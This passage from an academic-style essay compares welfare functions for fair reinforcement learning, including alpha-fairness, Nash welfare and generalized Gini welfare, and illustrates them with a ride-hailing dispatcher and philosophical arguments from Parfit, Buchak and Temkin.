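Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, explains why one might choose this family over other concave curves. Monotonicity, symmetry (another name for anonymity), continuity and separability already lead to a sum of separate terms. Cousins adds independence of common scale, under which multiplying everybody's return by the same number never changes a ranking. The ratio between two drivers' marginal weights can then depend only on the ratio between their returns,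 which requires a slope of the form u^(−α). The sum becomes the power mean itself if doubling every return must also double welfare and welfare must be 1 when everybody has 1. Pigou–Dalton then rules out p above 1, which would favour the better off.

A prioritarian has good reason to reject independence of common scale, so Cousins goes too far in concluding that power means are effectively the only reasonable family of welfare functions. Under this axiom, anyone who prefers (2, 2) to (1, 4) must also prefer (2000, 2000) to (1000, 4000). But if a driver who earns 1 cannot afford to eat and a driver who earns 1000 lives comfortably, one might insist on the equal split in the first choice and take the larger total in the second. Parfit's view concerns absolute levels, so it allows a curve that bends sharply around subsistence and hardly at all above it. The axiom's advantage for a designer is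 convenience, since changing from dollars to cents leaves every ranking unchanged, whereas it makes a variance penalty a hundred times as strong.

### From incomes to networks to learning agents

Adler and Norheim note that welfare economists have used sums of concave transforms since the 1970s, well before Parfit's lecture. In 1970, the economist Anthony Atkinson used the curve now called alpha-fairness to measure income inequality and introduced the equally distributed equivalent. Atkinson's index is the fraction of total income that a society could give up without loss of welfare if it shared the rest equally.

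Engineers arrived at the same formula while studying internet traffic. Under TCP, which controls most of this traffic, a connection that passes through many congested links tends to get a low rate. Frank Kelly had proposed calling an allocation proportionally fair if, for a switch to any other feasible allocation, the sum of all connections' percentage changes in rate would be zero or negative. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, generalized this test by dividing each connection's change by its original rate raised to the power α instead of by the rate itself. They proved that an allocation passes the new test exactly when it maximizes the alpha-fair sum.

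One of Mo and Walrand's examples has three connections. A long one crosses two links, and each link also carries one short connection. If both links have a capacity of 1 and the long connection gets a rate of x, each short one can have 1 − x. The total rate is highest at x = 0, where the long connection gets nothing. Proportional fairness gives the long connection 1/3 and the short ones 2/3 each. With α = 2 the long connection gets about 0.41, and as α grows its rate approaches 1/2. They say it is controversial which of these allocations is fair, because at equal rates the long connection uses more of the network than the short ones.

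The parameter matters here because each unit given to the long connection takes one unit from each of the other two. If all three shared a single link, any strictly concave curve would lead to an equal split. The same holds for a dispatcher whose drivers are interchangeable, as Tu and colleagues' theorem implied for a wider class of measures.

When one link is larger than the other, the limit as α grows also shows the advantage of leximin over maximizing the minimum alone. With capacities of 1 and 3, the rates approach 0.5 for the long connection, 0.5 for its neighbour on the small link and 2.5 for its neighbour on the large one. The minimum would still be 0.5 if the third connection got only 0.5 and the rest of its link's capacity went unused.

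A separable objective is also easy to pursue without central control. In Mo and Walrand's protocol for α = 1, each sender tries to keep a fixed number of its own packets waiting in the network's queues, which requires knowing only its own rate and delays. In a simulation with five connections, the busiest carried 3.1 times as much traffic as the slowest under a standard version of TCP, and 1.3 times as much under the new protocol. When Mo and Walrand gave some connections larger targets, those connections' traffic rose almost in proportion. Unequal targets act as weights on the terms of the sum, so the objective no longer satisfies anonymity but still satisfies strong Pareto.

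Researchers who study learning agents took this family of welfare functions largely from work on dividing resources. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in Dynamic Fair Allocation* (Balseiro and Xia, 2022) uses power means to score policies for allocating goods that arrive one at a time, such as donated food or organs. Fan and colleagues design their learning algorithm for power means with p below 1 and treat Nash welfare as the standard case.

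### Why the product?

Nash welfare, the product of the returns, is named after John Nash's solution to how two bargainers should divide a gain. For positive returns, its logarithm is the alpha-fair sum at α = 1, so Nash welfare is one of many prioritarian rules. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) argues that it is the only acceptable one.

In their model an agent acts for a fixed number of steps, and each of n people has their own reward function. A policy's value for a person is that person's expected return. Mandal and Gan propose four axioms for any measure that scores policies by these values. Two are strong Pareto and anonymity. A version of continuity requires that if policy B ranks between A and C, some blend of A and C is exactly as good as B. (The blend mixes how often the policies take each action in each state, because then everybody's value changes in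 a straight line from one policy to the other.)

The remaining axiom, "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality", makes the ranking of two policies depend only on the ratio between each person's values under them. If a new policy doubles one driver's value and halves another's, the ranking is the same whether the first driver goes from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. Mandal and Gan prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies by the product of people's values.

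An example with two drivers shows why. Suppose (2, 2) were better than (1, 4). The change from (1, 4) to (2, 2) doubles the first driver's value and halves the second's, and so does the change from (2, 2) to (4, 1). By the ratio axiom, (4, 1) would then be better than (2, 2), and so better than (1, 4). But anonymity makes (4, 1) and (1, 4) equally good. Supposing that (2, 2) is worse leads to the same contradiction, so all three must tie, and each has a product of 4. By strong Pareto, higher products then rank above lower ones. The argument extends to larger groups if the ratios rotate through everyone in turn. It requires no axiom about the worse off and, when all values are positive, no continuity axiom. The result depends mostly on the ratio axiom, and the product satisfies Pigou–Dalton only because a fixed amount is a larger proportion of a small value than of a large one.

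The case for Nash welfare thus depends on whether only ratios should matter. Mandal and Gan criticize both the minimum and generalized Gini welfare for violating this axiom. In their example, multiplied here by a constant, the minimum selects (4, 4) over (6, 3). Multiplying the second driver's values by four leaves each driver's ratio between the two options unchanged, but the minimum then selects (6, 12) over (4, 16).

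If the drivers' returns are comparable, though, this reversal makes sense. In the first choice, the second driver is worse off and gains from (4, 4). In the second choice, the first driver is worse off and loses from (4, 16). The product favours (6, 3) by 18 to 16 and (6, 12) by 72 to 64, because it takes no account of which driver is worse off. Multiplying one driver's returns by a constant can change who is worse off, but it never changes a ranking by the product. The axiom rules out the comparison between drivers that a prioritarian needs.

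The ratio axiom also fixes α at 1, and so fixes how much priority the worse off receive. In Nagel's case, with Parfit's figures, the product is 200 for the city and 225 for the suburb, so α = 1 ranks the suburb higher. The city ranks higher only if α exceeds about 1.88, so anyone who is sure that the family should move to the city must reject the axiom.

The best defence of Nash welfare is that returns are often not comparable. Balseiro and Xia observe that it protects a planner against people who might exaggerate how much they value a resource, because somebody who multiplies every reported value by ten gains nothing. Fan and colleagues tested the same property with an agent that collected gold, gems and swords, with a separate reward for each. A weighted-sum agent tended to neglect swords, but when the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, it went after swords and ignored gems.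 The agent with the Nash objective collected roughly the same mix both times. A planner who can't tell whether one person's unit is worth as much as another's has more reason to want this stability than a planner whose drivers are all paid in dollars.

### What the product guarantees

Mandal and Gan also compare the Nash policy with the max-min policy, which maximizes the lowest value. If the max-min policy gives everyone a positive value, the Nash policy gives each person at least 1/n of what the max-min policy gives them.

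The proof uses Kelly's test. A policy with the highest product is proportionally fair, so if the agent switched to any other policy, the percentage changes in people's values would add up to zero or less. Equivalently, if we divide each person's value under the other policy by their value under the Nash policy, the n ratios add up to at most n. No ratio is negative, so none can exceed n, which means nobody's value can be more than n times as high under the other policy. This holds for every alternative, not only the max-min policy in the theorem. With four drivers, each one receives under the Nash policy at least a quarter of the most that any dispatcher could have given them, even one that served nobody else.

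The guarantee is weak in a large group, and Mandal and Gan show that it cannot be improved. In a version of their example with ten people, one action gives everybody 0.01, and another gives nine people 1 and the tenth almost nothing. The max-min policy always takes the first action. The Nash policy takes the second about 90 per cent of the time, which raises nine people's value from 0.01 to about 0.9 and lowers the tenth's to about 0.001. A defender of maximin will object that the tenth person loses nine tenths of their value and ends up the worst off, while a utilitarian will object that the Nash policy still takes the first action about 10 per cent of the time.

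### When somebody has nothing

The marginal weight u^(−α) is positive for positive returns, but a driver who gets no trips has a return of 0. A single zero makes the product zero, so Nash welfare is the same for (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1000). An agent with this objective is therefore indifferent between keeping (0, 1000) and levelling it down to (0, 0).

Every α of 1 or more has this defect, because the transform (log u or −1/u, for example) falls to minus infinity as u approaches 0, and a sum that contains minus infinity stays there however much anyone else gains. Values of α below 1 avoid the problem. With α = 0.5 and g(u) = 2√u, a utility of 0 adds 0 to the sum, so (0, 1) scores 2 and (0, 1000) scores about 63.

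Pigou–Dalton fails along with strong Pareto, because (0, 5, 5) is no better than (0, 2, 8) when both products are zero. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, accordingly says that power means with p below 1 strictly encourage redistribution "except around 0". Separability also fails, because the ranking can depend on the level of a driver whom the choice does not affect. For example, (0, 1) and (0, 1000) tie, but (1, 1000) is better than (1, 1).

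The axiomatic results therefore hold without qualification only for positive returns. In *An Axiomatic Theory*, Cousins requires strict monotonicity only when nobody is at zero, but makes no such exception for separability. Balseiro and Xia require only weak monotonicity, and present power means with p of 1 or less, including the minimum, as exactly the functions that satisfy six axioms. But one of the six is separability, which Nash welfare violates at zero. The minimum violates it even among positive returns, since (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.5) tie but (2, 3) beats (1, 3). Mandal and Gan say Nash welfare satisfies strong Pareto, although rewards in their model can be 0 and their uniqueness proof covers only lists of positive values. If every available policy leaves somebody with 0, Nash welfare is 0 for all of them, so they all count as optimal.

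Zeros also cause trouble during training. Under the raw product, a driver's marginal weight is the product of everybody else's returns. If two drivers have nothing, every weight is zero, and a small step in any direction looks as good as any other. Under the geometric mean, a tiny error in estimating a very low return can produce a large error in welfare. When one driver has 100 and another goes from 0 to 0.01, the mean rises from 0 to 1. Cousins's 2021 paper gives this instability as one reason for minimizing power means of losses, such as waiting times, with p of at least 1. An error in such a mean is never larger than the largest error in the individual losses.

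The common fix is to add a small constant ε > 0 to each return before taking logarithms. Fan and colleagues maximize the sum of ln(uᵢ + ε). With ε = 1, (0, 1) scores 0.69 and (0, 1000) scores 6.91. A driver's marginal weight becomes 1/(uᵢ + ε), which is positive at zero and never more than 1/ε. The new objective is still a sum of concave transforms, and for non-negative returns it satisfies all five axioms that single out prioritarianism. But it is no longer Nash welfare, because it violates the ratio axiom and independence of common scale.

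The size of the constant can decide whether somebody ends up with nothing. Compare (0, 1000) with (10, 10). The plain product favours (10, 10), by 100 to 0. With ε = 1 the products become 1 × 1001 = 1001 and 11 × 11 = 121, so the agent leaves the first driver without income. The ranking switches when ε is about 0.102, so values of 0.1 and 1 lead to opposite choices, though both may look negligible beside a return of 1000. If the company switches from dollars to cents and keeps the same ε, the constant shrinks to a hundredth of its former size relative to the returns.

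As ε shrinks towards zero, the ranking approaches a two-step rule that first minimizes the number of people with nothing and then maximizes the product of the nonzero returns. A designer could adopt this rule directly. It satisfies strong Pareto, but it is not continuous and, like the threshold view, gives absolute priority to people at the bottom. For example, it ranks (0.001, 0.001) above (0, 1000).

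The constant is easier to defend if it stands for something real, such as a base payment that every driver receives even without any trips. Then ε has a definite size, and uᵢ + ε is what the driver takes home. A small constant is not enough when losses are large, because log(uᵢ + ε) is still undefined for a return of −ε or below. Fan and colleagues consider only policies under which nobody's accumulated reward is negative.

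## Weighting by rank: generalized Gini welfare, and whether unaffected people should count

Generalized Gini welfare multiplies each driver's untransformed return by a weight that depends on the driver's rank. It works for zero and negative returns, so a designer doesn't have to add a constant such as ε. Unlike a concave sum, however, it is not separable, so the earnings of a driver whom a decision doesn't affect can determine which option is better. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a fault.

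### How the weights work

Sort the returns from lowest to highest and write u₍₁₎ for the lowest, u₍₂₎ for the next and so on. The welfare function is

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0.

Suppose three drivers earn (4, 1, 10) and the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The sorted list is (1, 4, 10), so W = 3 + 8 + 10 = 21. Dividing the weights by 6, so they sum to 1, gives 3.5, the equally distributed equivalent. The drivers' mean return is 5.

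One can also find W without sorting, by trying every way of assigning the weights to the drivers and keeping the lowest score:

W = the minimum, over all permutations σ, of w_σ(1)u₁ + … + w_σ(n)uₙ.

In the example, the six assignments give scores of 21, 24, 27, 33, 36 and 39. The sorted assignment always gives the lowest score. If the larger of two weights falls on the higher of two returns, swapping the weights lowers the score by the difference between the weights times the difference between the returns.

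The marginal weight of the driver at rank k is w_k. When one driver earns more and nobody earns less, at least one entry in the sorted list rises and none falls, so positive weights give strong Pareto. If an amount t moves from the driver at rank j to a poorer one at rank i, and the order stays the same, W changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ)t, which is positive because the weights decrease. If a larger transfer changes the order, one can split it into stages that don't, so decreasing weights give Pigou–Dalton. With weights of 2 and 1, for example, (1, 5) scores 7. Levelling down to (1, 1) lowers the score to 3, and a transfer to (3, 3) raises it to 9.

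Rank weights make it unusually hard to justify moving away from an equal distribution. Suppose two drivers earn 5 each, and a new schedule would give one of them 1.5 more and the other 1 less. Nash welfare, the product of their earnings, would rise from 25 to 26. Any smooth concave sum gives two drivers with equal returns equal marginal weights, so it would also rise if the gain were 1.5 times the loss and both were small enough. With rank weights of 2 and 1, the driver who falls behind gets the larger weight however small the gap, so W would drop from 15 to 14.5. It would rise only if the gain were more than twice the loss.

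Equal weights make W the plain total, which fails Pigou–Dalton. At the other extreme, the weights (1, 0, …, 0) count only the lowest return, which gives maximin. As *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* points out, maximin is only weakly Pareto-monotone and also fails Pigou–Dalton. For example, it ignores a transfer that changes (1, 2, 8) into (1, 4, 6). Weights such as 1, ε and ε², with a small positive ε, come close to maximin without either failure. As ε shrinks, the ranking of any two distributions approaches leximin. The paper also questions whether a designer should go that far, since leximin prefers (1, 1, 1) to (0, 100, 100). Weights of 3, 2 and 1 reverse that preference, with scores of 6 and 300.

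### Extra income and optimization

The economist John Weymark introduced this family in 1981 and characterised it by a condition about sources of income. The condition applies to two distributions that put the drivers in the same order from poorest to richest. If a new source of income, such as tips, gives each driver the same amount in one distribution as in the other and preserves that order, the ranking of the two distributions must stay the same. Together with continuity, this makes welfare linear in the sorted returns, with a fixed weight for each rank. Anonymity extends the rule to unsorted lists, strong Pareto makes the weights positive, and Pigou–Dalton makes them decrease from poorest to richest.

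The simplest new source is a fixed payment to everybody. With weights of 3 and 1, (1, 9) scores 12 and (3, 4) scores 13. If the company pays every driver 10 more, the scores become 52 and 53, so the second distribution still ranks higher. The Nash welfare ranking reverses, because the products are 9 and 12 before the payment and 209 and 182 after it. A change of currency doesn't affect a Gini ranking either. No strictly concave sum preserves its rankings under both changes. A fixed payment can change an alpha-fairness ranking but a change of currency can't, and the reverse is true for a sum of exponential curves.

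Whether this is an advantage depends on what a return of zero means. If the engineers could just as well have subtracted a fixed running cost from every return, the choice between two policies shouldn't depend on whether they did. But if a driver with a return of zero cannot eat, a prioritarian will think the ranking should change, as it does under Nash welfare, because the payment lifts both drivers out of hardship and makes the first driver's extra 2 less urgent.

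The minimum form shows that W is concave, because a minimum of linear functions is concave. A blend of two lists of returns therefore scores at least as much as the same blend of their scores. For example, suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and two dispatch policies give a pair of drivers returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each policy scores 10, but a dispatcher that follows each one half the time gives both drivers an expected return of 5, which scores 15. If the agent can randomize in this way, any local maximum of W over the achievable lists of expected returns is also a global maximum, as it is for concave sums. A search over a neural network's parameters can still get stuck.

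Gini welfare is also made of linear pieces. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use this to argue that at least one policy with the highest Gini welfare also maximizes some fixed weighted sum. Engineers can then adapt existing methods that learn the best policy for every weighted sum. The result holds only if policies can be randomized. If the dispatcher has to commit to (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4), Gini welfare is highest at (4, 4), with a score of 12, but no fixed weighted sum is highest there. If the dispatcher can randomize, (5, 5) becomes available and maximizes the equally weighted sum, but so do (10, 0) and (0, 10). Maximizing a weighted sum can therefore narrow the search to a set that contains the fair policy, but it may not identify that policy.

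### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

The philosopher Lara Buchak has given the fullest moral argument for rank weights. Her *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) starts from a similarity between gambles and distributions. Someone who leaves a dull, secure job, worth 4 to them, for a start-up might face a 20 per cent chance of a life worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. The same figures can describe a policy that gives 20 per cent of the population lives worth 1, 50 per cent lives worth 4, and so on.

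The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the secure job's. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of calculation to defend utilitarianism. He imagined an impartial observer behind a veil of ignorance, who doesn't know which member of society they are and gives each possibility the same probability. An observer who maximizes expected utility prefers the society with the highest average utility.

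Buchak keeps the veil and the equal probabilities but changes the theory of rational choice. Divide the gamble into layers. You are certain to get at least 1, you have an 80 per cent chance of at least 3 more, a 30 per cent chance of at least another 2, and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. Expected utility multiplies each layer by its probability p. Buchak multiplies it by r(p), where the risk function r expresses how much the person cares about benefits that arrive only in the better cases. For a cautious person with r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

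1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1001,

so this person keeps the secure job. Buchak holds that such caution is rational.

Behind the veil, this calculation produces generalized Gini welfare. In a group of n people, the weight at rank k is r((n − k + 1)/n) − r((n − k)/n). For three people and r(p) = p², the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, the same as when the mean is multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient. Buchak's *Relative Priority* uses weights of 5, 3 and 1, which give (200, 100, 300) a score of 1,400 and (200, 200, 200) a score of 1,800. The paper also offers a rationale for rank weights that doesn't depend on inequality being bad, which is that the welfare of the worse off counts for more in how good things are overall.

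People differ in how much risk they accept, so the argument must explain why the person behind the veil should be cautious. Nebel reports in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak thinks a choice for others is justified if no reasonable person could reject it as too risky. The chooser should therefore be as cautious as is reasonable. Buchak considers it unreasonable to stay home forever for fear of a car accident, so the standard is meant to be less cautious than maximin.

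Every step of the argument has critics. Anyone who accepts expected utility as the theory of rational choice can return to Harsanyi's conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a more basic objection, that a veil of ignorance is the wrong way to justify a distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that the assumption of equal chances is untenable and that Buchak's theory fails for one of its most important cases, John Rawls's question about distribution. Nebel's own objection concerns policies with uncertain outcomes. The argument also gives a designer a reason to use decreasing weights but not to choose 3, 2 and 1 in particular, since nobody has specified how much caution is reasonable.

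### Able, Baker and Rick

The Encyclopedia shows what happens without separability, using an example with three people and weights of 3, 2 and 1. Moving from the first plan to the second gives Able 4 more and Baker 10 less, but doesn't affect Rick, who lives far away.

| | Able | Baker | Rick | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, Rick at 70 | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| Second plan, Rick at 70 | 54 | 90 | 70 | **392** |
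| First plan, Rick at 10 | 50 | 100 | 10 | **230** |
| Second plan, Rick at 10 | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

When Rick is at 70, he ranks between Able and Baker. Able has a weight of 3 and Baker a weight of 1, so the second plan changes the score by 3 × 4 − 1 × 10 = +2 and scores higher. When Rick is at 10, Able moves up to the middle rank, with a weight of 2. The second plan then changes the score by 2 × 4 − 1 × 10 = −2, so the first plan scores higher.

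Other weights don't stop Rick from affecting the choice. With Rick in the middle, Able's weight is w₁/w₃ times Baker's. With Rick at the bottom, it is w₂/w₃ times Baker's, which is always smaller. For some trades between Able and Baker, the exchange rate falls between these two ratios, so the choice depends on Rick's rank. Under a concave sum, Rick adds the same amount to both options' scores, so he cannot change the choice.

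Parfit's Egyptology argument, as the Encyclopedia calls it, explains why many philosophers find this dependence absurd. Parfit directed it at average utilitarianism, which makes the value of having a child depend on whether the child would raise or lower the average welfare of all lives ever lived. If the ancient Egyptians lived very well, having a child now is more likely to be bad. Parfit thought that research in Egyptology couldn't be relevant to such a decision. The same argument applies to Able and Baker. If Rick had been an ancient Egyptian, a historian's discovery that Rick's welfare was 10, not 70, would be a reason to take the 4 away from Able and give Baker back the 10.

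Larry Temkin's asteroid example supports the view that unaffected people should count. Space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit. In one version, the inhabitants are much better off than people on every other planet, and in the other they are much worse off. Their own level of well-being and the size of the benefit are the same in both, so a prioritarian must say that diverting the asteroid does equal good. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more when the inhabitants are the worst off in the universe. Rank weighting also makes the benefit count for more in that case.

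Prioritarians can reply that when the inhabitants are the best off, it's a pity that the asteroid can't go to a poorer planet, where it would do more good, but this doesn't make the benefit to the inhabitants any smaller. The reply explains why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't show that the travellers should make the same sacrifice in both. One could test it by supposing that no asteroid could ever reach another planet, so that there is no missed opportunity to regret. Anyone who still thinks the travellers owe more to the poorest planet shares Temkin's concern with comparative fairness.

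A defender of rank weights can answer the Egyptology argument by saying that one outcome is better than another only relative to a group. If the group is just Able and Baker, Rick's level is irrelevant. If it also includes Rick, his level affects how much theirs contribute to the good of the group. This is consistent, but somebody has to choose the group. For a ride-hailing company, it could be the drivers on tonight's shift, everyone in the city or the whole national fleet, and the choice can change how two drivers share their trips.

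If drivers mind earning less than their colleagues, Rick's income affects Able's well-being, so a separable function of well-being already reflects this, but a separable function of dollars does not. One can therefore reject Temkin's view and still use rank weights for dollar returns, as a rough substitute for a measure of how drivers feel.

### What the agent needs to know

The Encyclopedia lists among the advantages of separability that it lets a decision-maker ignore people whom the decision is certain not to affect. Suppose a company operates in two cities that share no drivers or passengers. If it maximizes a concave sum, its engineers can train a dispatcher for each city separately, and the two best local policies together are the best policy overall. This may not hold under generalized Gini welfare. If Able and Baker work in one city and Rick in the other, the first city's dispatcher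 cannot choose between its two plans without knowing how well off Rick is.

Ranks also depend on returns over the whole episode, so the agent must track what people have already received. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, two people have accumulated (10, 0), and the weights are 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the other. The last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). An agent that considers only future rewards scores these 2 and 5 and chooses the equal split. But the final returns would be (10, 10) or (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so the agent should give everything to the person who has nothing. A concave sum also requires running totals, but only for the people the action affects.

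A dispatcher doesn't always need exact information about everyone, because an unaffected person matters only through the ranks of the others. In a large fleet, it can estimate a driver's rank from a random sample. With r(p) = p², a driver who earns more than a share q of the fleet has 2(1 − q) times the average weight. A sample of 100 drivers will usually place the median driver within 10 percentage points of the true rank, so the estimated weight will be between 0.8 and 1.2 when it should be 1. A biased sample is more dangerous, because if the poorest drivers are rarely online when the system samples, it will give some moderately paid drivers the weight that belongs to the poorest.

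A new user can also change the weights. With r(p) = p², Able and Baker alone have weights of 3 and 1, and the second plan scores higher, 252 to 250. Suppose a third driver joins who earns 110 under either plan. The weights become 5, 3 and 1, and the first plan scores higher, 660 to 650. Able loses 4 only because a richer driver has joined the platform.

A designer can reduce this effect by making each weight a fixed fraction of the one before, as in 1, 1/2, 1/4. The ratio between two drivers' weights then depends only on how many people rank between them, so a newcomer who is richer or poorer than both does not change it. But in a large fleet this rule is close to maximin, because with halving, the tenth-poorest driver has only 1/512 of the poorest driver's weight.

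### The welfare diffusion objection

Concave sums have their own problem when the number of people changes. Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, compares ten people at 49 with five people at 100 and five at nothing. Prioritarians prefer the first outcome, which is plausible. With g(u) = √u, the first outcome scores 10 × 7 = 70 and the second scores 5 × 10 = 50. Now suppose that the five people with nothing never exist. They contributed nothing to the sum, so the scores are still 70 and 50. The concave sum therefore ranks the larger population higher, although its total well-being is 490 rather than 500 and the five people who exist either way would be about twice as well off in the smaller one. The philosopher Ingmar Persson calls this implication the desirability of welfare diffusion.

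A prioritarian can answer that the view compares only outcomes with the same people in them, so it isn't committed to a sum when the number of people changes. Francis therefore gives an argument that doesn't assume a sum. Suppose there is one person at 100, and we add a second at 1, whose life is barely worth living. By a principle called Mere Addition, adding a life worth living doesn't make things worse. Now suppose (100, 1) changes to (50, 49). The total drops from 101 to 99, but a prioritarian who gives enough weight to the worse off, for example by using √u, will prefer (50, 49). If one person at 100 were at least as good as (50, 49), it would then be better than (100, 1), which contradicts Mere Addition. So one person at 100 is not at least as good as two at about half that level.

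Egalitarians can reject Mere Addition by saying that adding the second person creates inequality. Prioritarians can't easily say this, because on their view only absolute levels matter, and that person's level is good. Francis argues that the same concern with absolute levels supports separability even when the number of people changes, and that separability in turn supports Mere Addition.

Francis and the Encyclopedia discuss several replies:

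- **Take the mean.** If one averages the transformed levels, ten people at 49 score 7 and five at 100 score 10, so the smaller population wins. But adding somebody at 90 to a world where everyone is at 100 then makes it worse, and Parfit's point about the Egyptians applies again.
- **Set a critical level.** Only lives above some level l add value, so each person contributes g(u) − g(l). With √u and l = 25, ten people at 49 score 20 and five at 100 score 25. The problem returns at higher levels, however. Ten people at 196 score 90 and five at 400 score 75, although the smaller group has the larger total. Francis proves that plausible critical-level views cannot escape the objection in general.
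- **Quarantine the problem.** Parfit compared changing numbers with infinite quantities, which cause trouble for theories that work well in finite cases. Francis answers that this comparison would help only if every theory had the same trouble. The plain total extends to different numbers without favouring diffusion, though it has a notorious difficulty of its own. A large enough population of lives barely worth living can have a higher total than ten billion excellent lives.
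- **Question the scale.** Perhaps nobody has reliable intuitions about total amounts of well-being. In that case, Francis replies, nobody has reliable intuitions about giving priority to equal-sized benefits either. One can also measure well-being in years of good life, which people understand.
- **Accept the conclusion.** Francis expects many prioritarians to think it better to raise two people from 1 to 20 than one person from 20 to 100. With Mere Addition, this means that thirty billion people at 20 would be no worse than ten billion at 100. Francis finds that hard to believe, but notes that every theory in this area has some unattractive implication.

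The objection is serious for a theory about which people should exist. It is weaker against a dispatcher that adds or drops drivers, since a driver who leaves the platform still exists. If five drivers share all the trips and five others stay home with nothing, the relevant comparison is the one where prioritarians plausibly prefer ten people at 49. But if the other five could earn 60 elsewhere, bringing them in at 49 makes all ten worse off, and an objective that records outsiders as zero will score this as an improvement.

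### A sum or a mean

Siddique and colleagues design their algorithms for a fixed number of users. The agent can then maximize either the sum or the mean of the transformed returns, because dividing by a fixed number of users doesn't change the ranking. Adding a constant to g doesn't change it either. Both choices affect what the agent does once it can add or remove users.

Suppose the agent maximizes the sum of g(u) over drivers, and dropping a driver removes their term from the sum. With g(u) = 2√u, which is alpha-fairness with α = 0.5, every driver with a positive return adds to the sum, so the agent has a reason to take on as many as it can, even at very low pay. With logarithms, a driver who earns less than 1 contributes a negative amount, so the agent gains by dropping that driver. Whether a driver falls below 1 depends on the unit, since 50 cents counts as 0.5 in dollars and 50 in cents.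 With α = 2, g(u) = −1/u and every driver's contribution is negative, so the agent does best by dropping everybody. For example, two drivers who earn 100 each together score −0.02, one scores −0.01, and an empty platform scores 0.

An agent that maximizes a mean has a reason to drop its worst-off users. Removing anyone whose return is below the equally distributed equivalent raises the mean of the transformed returns. If two drivers earn (1, 5), dropping the first raises the geometric mean from 2.24 to 5, Gini welfare with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 from 2 to 5, and the minimum from 1 to 5. Strong Pareto doesn't prevent this, because it only compares outcomes for the same set of people, and dropping a driver changes the set.

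The simplest remedy is to choose the list of people before the agent acts and keep counting everyone on it. If the first driver leaves and earns nothing, the returns become (0, 5), and Gini welfare falls from 2 to 1.25. If the driver finds work that pays 3, the returns become (3, 5) and welfare rises to 3.5, as it should. To apply this rule, the company would have to find out what former drivers earn elsewhere.

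## Does the Pareto principle fully block levelling down?

For a fixed list of people, strong Pareto prevents an agent from preferring a levelled-down outcome overall, but weak Pareto allows it to be indifferent between that outcome and the original. Neither version answers the Levelling Down Objection as Parfit stated it. He objected to the claim that levelling down makes things better in one respect, and someone can accept that claim while agreeing that levelling down makes things worse on balance.

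### The overall ranking

If y results from levelling down x, then nobody is worse off in x than in y and somebody is better off, so x is better according to strong Pareto. An agent that maximizes a Pareto-monotone welfare function will therefore never choose y when it could bring about x for certain. This argument doesn't cover choices between uncertain prospects, and strong Pareto doesn't rule out large losses for the better off that bring somebody else a small gain.

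A Pareto-monotone function prevents levelling down by ranking whole outcomes, and a check on each separate step would be weaker. Suppose a designer keeps a score with an oversized penalty, the total minus twice the gap, but adds a filter that blocks any step that harms somebody and benefits nobody. The filter stops the agent from moving directly from (1, 5) to (1, 1). But Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, describes levelling down in two steps. First the better-off person drops to just below the other, who gains slightly, so that (1, 5) might become (1.1, 0.9). Then both move to the worse-off person's original level, which gives (1, 1). Somebody gains in each step, so both steps pass the filter, and the score rises from −2 to 1.6 and then to 2. A Pareto-monotone function gives (1, 1) a lower score than (1, 5), so no series of steps that each raise the score can lead from (1, 5) to (1, 1).

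Even a prioritarian can fall into the two-step trap by applying the weights carelessly. Weber considers a version of the view that multiplies a person's entire gain or loss by a weight fixed at that person's starting level. Suppose three drivers earn (4, 2, 2), and the weight is 1/u, as it is for the logarithmic form of Nash welfare. A change to (2, 1, 5) scores

−2 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = +0.5.

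From there, a change to (2, 2, 2) scores 1 × 1 − 3 × 1/5 = +0.4. Both changes look like improvements, but together they only take 2 away from the first driver. Nash welfare, the product of the returns, falls at each step, from 16 to 10 to 8. The mistake is to weight the third driver's whole gain as if that driver's return stayed at 2, when the weight should fall as the return rises towards 5. Weber concludes that prioritarians should apply the weight to each further unit of benefit. Engineers have the same reason to keep training steps small and to recompute the marginal weights as returns change.

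### Ties under maximin

Maximin satisfies weak Pareto but ties (1, 1) with (1, 5). Training an agent to maximize the lowest return neither rewards nor penalizes a move from (1, 5) to (1, 1), so the agent may settle on either outcome, depending on its initial policy and on chance. Nash welfare also fails to penalize levelling down when some driver has nothing.

Weak Pareto alone doesn't rule out a preference for levelling down. Suppose a designer ranks outcomes by the lowest return and breaks ties in favour of the smaller gap between returns. Whenever everybody gains, the lowest return rises, so this rule satisfies weak Pareto. Yet it ranks (1, 1) above (1, 5). A continuous welfare function that satisfies weak Pareto can be indifferent to levelling down but can never favour it. If such a function ranked (1, 1) above (1, 5), it would also rank (1, 1) above (1 + δ, 5 + δ) for a small enough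 positive δ. But everybody gains in moving from (1, 1) to (1 + δ, 5 + δ), so weak Pareto requires the opposite ranking.

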